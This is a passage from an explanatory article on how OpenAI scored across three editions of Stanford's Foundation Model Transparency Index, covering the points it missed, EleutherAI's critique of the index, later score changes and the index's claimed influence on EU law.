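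OpenAI presumably had much of this information. Other developers published hardly any more of it than OpenAI did. Only the three open developers earned the point for the number of applications, which they got because Hugging Face's website shows which of the apps it hosts use each model. Bommasani and colleagues called this count a poor proxy for the true number.

OpenAI missed 14 downstream points. It could have earned five of them without changing its conduct, by either describing its practice or stating that it had none. These five points cover detecting machine-generated text, giving reasons for enforcement, enforcing the model behavior policy, sharing usage data with outsiders and offering redress. For each, the scorers found either no such statement or too little detail.

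### The points that other developers earned

OpenAI missed 52 points across all three domains. Eighteen of those points went to no developer, and each of the other 34 went to at least one.

| Domain | Missed by OpenAI | Met by no developer | Met by a closed rival | Met only by open developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 25 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Model | 13 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Downstream | 14 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
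| Total | 52 | 18 | 14 | 20 |

More than half of the 34 are upstream. Downstream, OpenAI earned most of the points that any developer earned, and most of the points it missed were missed by the other developers too.

The 14 points that OpenAI missed but closed rivals earned are the most realistic targets. Google alone earned eight of them. With all 14, OpenAI would have scored 62, eight points more than Meta. Three of the 20 points that only open developers earned would have required OpenAI to give outsiders GPT-4's weights or access to its training data. The other 17 would have required it only to disclose information, such as the model's size or the energy used to train it.

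## Responses, criticism and OpenAI's later scores

OpenAI privately contested some of its scores before the index came out but did not respond to a request for comment at the launch, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows*. Neither that article nor Lazzaro's *AI’s big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs* (2023), in Fortune, quotes any public statement from OpenAI about its score.

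Meta declined to comment on its first-place ranking. Amazon, which came last, told Axios that its rating was premature because Titan Text was still in private preview. That objection would not have applied to GPT-4, which had been out for seven months. Axios also noted that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had jointly called for specific transparency measures.

Lazzaro wrote that every company had failed. Bommasani told her that the team had expected secrecy, but that the companies disclosed even less than expected about data, computing power, labor and the effects of the models.

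OpenAI kept working with the researchers and submitted reports for both later editions. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) thank five OpenAI employees for their part in the third edition.

### The EleutherAI critique

On October 26, 2023, eight days after the launch, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a long critique of the index. Lambert ran it in his newsletter as *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, and EleutherAI posted it on its blog and later revised it. The four had a stake in BLOOMZ, the model that scored 53 for Hugging Face. They disclosed that they had worked on it or belonged to institutions that had.

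The critics' main argument is that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI distinguishes a model, which researchers create once and can describe in a paper, from a hosted service, which a company runs and governs through terms of service. Some indicators, such as whether users can appeal a ban, make sense only for a service. The critics counted more than ten indicators that did not apply to BLOOMZ. Its makers cannot know how many people it affects because anyone can download it, yet it lost points for not reporting that number.

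They also thought that a single score would encourage companies to tick boxes. Unlike a small research group, a large company can hire people to write something for every indicator. They disagreed that writing about possible harms makes a developer more transparent, and compared it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This objection matters for OpenAI because much of its lead over other developers came from what it wrote about risks and safeguards.

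In his introduction, Lambert added that outsiders cannot verify most of what a developer says about a closed model. For example, readers cannot check the claim in OpenAI's footnote that its data workers received a "market wage".

GPT-4 was the critics' main example of a score that was too high. It had earned half the points for Methods and half for Model Basics although, in their view, OpenAI had revealed nothing substantial about how it made the model. They wrote that GPT-4 would score 0 on an index designed for researchers. In the revised version, they conceded that regulators might find somewhat more value in OpenAI's disclosures, but still far less than 48 points' worth. They rescored BLOOMZ at 87 and later lowered that to 85.

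### Checking the critique against the scores

The new score for BLOOMZ would have widened Hugging Face's lead over OpenAI from 5 points to 37 without changing OpenAI's rank. But the critics published a full rescoring only for the model they had ties to, and a similar review might have raised other developers' scores too.

The critics were largely right about Model Basics, where none of GPT-4's three points was for information about how OpenAI made it. They were less fair about Methods, because OpenAI's outline of the training stages was not trivial, even though it had too little detail to reproduce the model. Without its five points in these two subdomains, GPT-4 would have scored 43 and dropped to fourth, behind Stability AI.

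Even by the critics' own standard, a score of 0 for GPT-4 is hard to defend, though a low score could be reasonable. They wrote that machine learning researchers generally consider work more transparent if its authors release the data, the model and the evaluation procedures. OpenAI released neither the training data nor the weights, but it tested GPT-4 on public benchmarks that others could run through the API.

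The critics' best evidence concerns model weights. They first overlooked that the index gives a point for releasing weights, and corrected this after hearing from the index team. The team told them that open weights helped a developer earn six points: full access to the model, basic access through queries, a procedure for granting access, a versioning protocol, a change log and a deprecation policy. EleutherAI replied that GPT-4 had five of the six, and Stanford CRFM's list of GPT-4's scores confirms this. OpenAI earned those five with its API, documentation and researcher program. So a company that already runs a well-documented service would directly gain only one point by releasing the weights. The critics added the two points for access to training data and calculated that the two questions they considered most fundamental were worth 3 points out of 100.

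Open developers had the higher average in all three domains. They might have led by more under different criteria, as the critics argued, so their lead does not refute the charge of bias. The gap was narrowest in the downstream domain, which has most of the indicators designed for hosted services, and OpenAI outscored all three open developers there. Biased criteria would produce this pattern, but OpenAI also published more about its policies.

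They were only partly right to complain that the researchers had not reported how much scores changed after companies objected. The researchers had published the averages, which Lazzaro had reported two days before the critique appeared, but not the changes for each company.

### The researchers' defense

The index team anticipated several of these objections in the 2023 paper. They acknowledged that companies can game transparency measures or use them to deflect scrutiny, and that transparency is not the same as responsible conduct. They argued that transparency can still benefit society if outside experts, independent auditors and affected communities take part. EleutherAI quotes these passages and objects that the team raised the problems but did not change the index's design to avoid them.

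The team also defended the indicators on user data, saying that a developer could earn points by stating that it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect a research project to disclaim in advance every practice that someone might later ask about. The rule makes the index fairer to developers who know the criteria, but it also lets them gain points with a single sentence. In the second edition, developers gained some points this way and others through substantial new disclosures.

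### May 2024: one more point for GPT-4

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each. The researchers had searched for the information themselves in 2023, but this time they asked 19 developers to submit reports, which could include information that was not yet public. Fourteen agreed. The average score rose from 37 to 58.

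OpenAI's score rose from 48 to 49. It kept its 7 upstream points and 20 model points and went from 21 to 22 downstream. Since most other developers gained far more or joined the index with higher scores, OpenAI fell from third of 10 to eleventh of 14.

OpenAI received the extra point for reporting that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text. EleutherAI had already mentioned the withdrawal in its critique. Stanford CRFM records no other new disclosure by OpenAI.

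The new procedure gave every company the same opportunity, and most used it more than OpenAI did. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. Three of them chose the same model as before, so their scores can be compared more directly. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2 and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. AI21 Labs started from only 25 points and had more easy points left to gain, but its increase shows that a company could still disclose a great deal about an existing closed model.

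Some of the industry's gains required little effort, as the critics had predicted. The average for Data Labor rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more developers said they used no outside data workers. Other gains were substantial. Six companies released new information about the computing power they had used, and AI21 Labs and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published estimates of their carbon emissions.

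The new figures on computing power also help test OpenAI's competition argument, which the 2023 scores on computing power could not do. AI21 Labs, another closed developer, reported using 6 × 10²³ operations. Its disclosure weakens OpenAI's case a little, but AI21 Labs may have had less to protect, and it stopped disclosing the figure in the next edition. Wan and colleagues later found that the developers whose models were thought to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about it.

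### December 2025: a lower score under new criteria

The third edition is much harder to compare with the first two because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and left only nine unchanged. They scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. OpenAI's model, the reasoning model o3, came seventh with a score of 35, down 14 points from GPT-4's score in 2024. The average was about 41.

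Six developers have appeared in all three editions:

| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Among these six, OpenAI went from second to fourth to fifth. (On the index's website, Bommasani and colleagues list Meta as fifth and OpenAI as sixth in 2025, but OpenAI scored higher.) In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), members of the team present the fall in scores as a decline in transparency but caution that the criteria had changed.

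OpenAI would have lost points under several of the new criteria even if it had disclosed as much about o3 as about GPT-4. It had earned two points for disclosing GPT-4's types of input and output. A single indicator now covers both of these along with the model's size, components and architecture, and a developer must disclose all five to earn the point. Evaluations on public benchmarks no longer count as reproducible unless the developer also publishes its code and prompts. To earn the point for describing capabilities, a developer must list those it specifically trained the model for. OpenAI earned all five Capabilities points in 2023 and one of four in 2025, and much of that drop probably comes from the stricter rules.

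Some of these changes address complaints in the EleutherAI critique. The critics had objected that GPT-4 earned easy points for basic information, and had pointed out that developers who rent computing power may not know how much energy they used. Under the new rules, such a developer can earn the energy point by explaining what information it lacks and who holds it. Wan and colleagues thank Lambert and two other outside researchers for reviewing the new indicators. They attribute the revision to recent research, changes in the industry and lessons from the earlier editions, including their discussions with companies.

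OpenAI also disclosed less about o3 than about GPT-4 in some areas. It had named Microsoft Azure in connection with GPT-4's training, but it did not disclose who provided the computing power for o3. Nine of the 13 companies did disclose their provider, which Wan and colleagues considered especially easy for most companies. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI had explained how it enforced its usage policy. The passage they quote from o3's system card mentions only that the model can refuse to use its image generator when a request may break OpenAI's policies. They also appear to count OpenAI among the companies that no longer adequately describe the stages of training and their objectives. OpenAI had earned two points for describing these for GPT-4.

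OpenAI disclosed even less about data workers for o3 than for GPT-4. GPT-4 had a footnote on labor protections, though it would have failed the new indicator, which also requires pay and location. The entry for o3 in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is "Not disclosed". OpenAI earned one of the 20 points on training data, for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. It earned none of the nine points for computing power.

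A few of the zeros are debatable, as in 2023. One indicator covers the methods a developer used to acquire its data. OpenAI wrote that o3's data included public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers had provided or generated. That covers several of the methods on the researchers' list, but the scorers found the description unclear. OpenAI also received no point for giving researchers free API credits, although it has offered them through its Researcher Access Program. That zero may reflect a missing detail in the report more than secrecy.

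OpenAI's 14-point loss cannot be divided exactly between less disclosure and stricter criteria, because only nine indicators were unchanged and a different model was assessed. As a rough comparison, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs faced the same new criteria and lost between 2 and 9 points each. The criteria therefore probably do not explain all of OpenAI's loss, unless they affected OpenAI more than the others, which is possible because it had been especially strong on some of the points that became harder to earn.

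The comparison with Anthropic is the least favorable to OpenAI. In 2023, OpenAI earned 16 points that Anthropic did not, and Anthropic earned 4 that OpenAI did not. In 2025, Anthropic earned 13 that OpenAI did not, and OpenAI earned two that Anthropic did not, for its program that rewards people for reporting flaws and its policy on keeping and deleting user data. OpenAI prepared its own 2025 report, while the index team compiled Anthropic's from public sources before Anthropic gave feedback. Reports compiled by the team scored about half as much on average as those prepared by companies, so this difference should, if anything, have favored OpenAI.

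OpenAI remained strong on safety. It was one of four companies that evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results at release, and one of three that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. It shared the highest score for Model Mitigations with Anthropic and IBM.

### The claimed influence on law

Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 index into the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. This is the researchers' own claim, and they give no evidence of which provisions came from the index. EleutherAI had worried about such influence. In the first version of the critique, Lambert and his co-authors wrote that adopting the index as regulation would be a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry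 they govern. They later cut that line but still expected the index to shape regulators' thinking.

Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act. His role makes it plausible that the index had some influence, but it also gives him an interest in how others judge both projects. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the Act itself requires little disclosure to the public. Developers mostly have to inform regulators and the businesses that use their models.

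The main exception is a public summary of the data used to train a model. The researchers aligned their 2025 indicators with the EU's template for that summary. They expected the EU requirement to raise scores from the 2026 edition onward. OpenAI has one of 20 points on training data, so its score could rise a lot.
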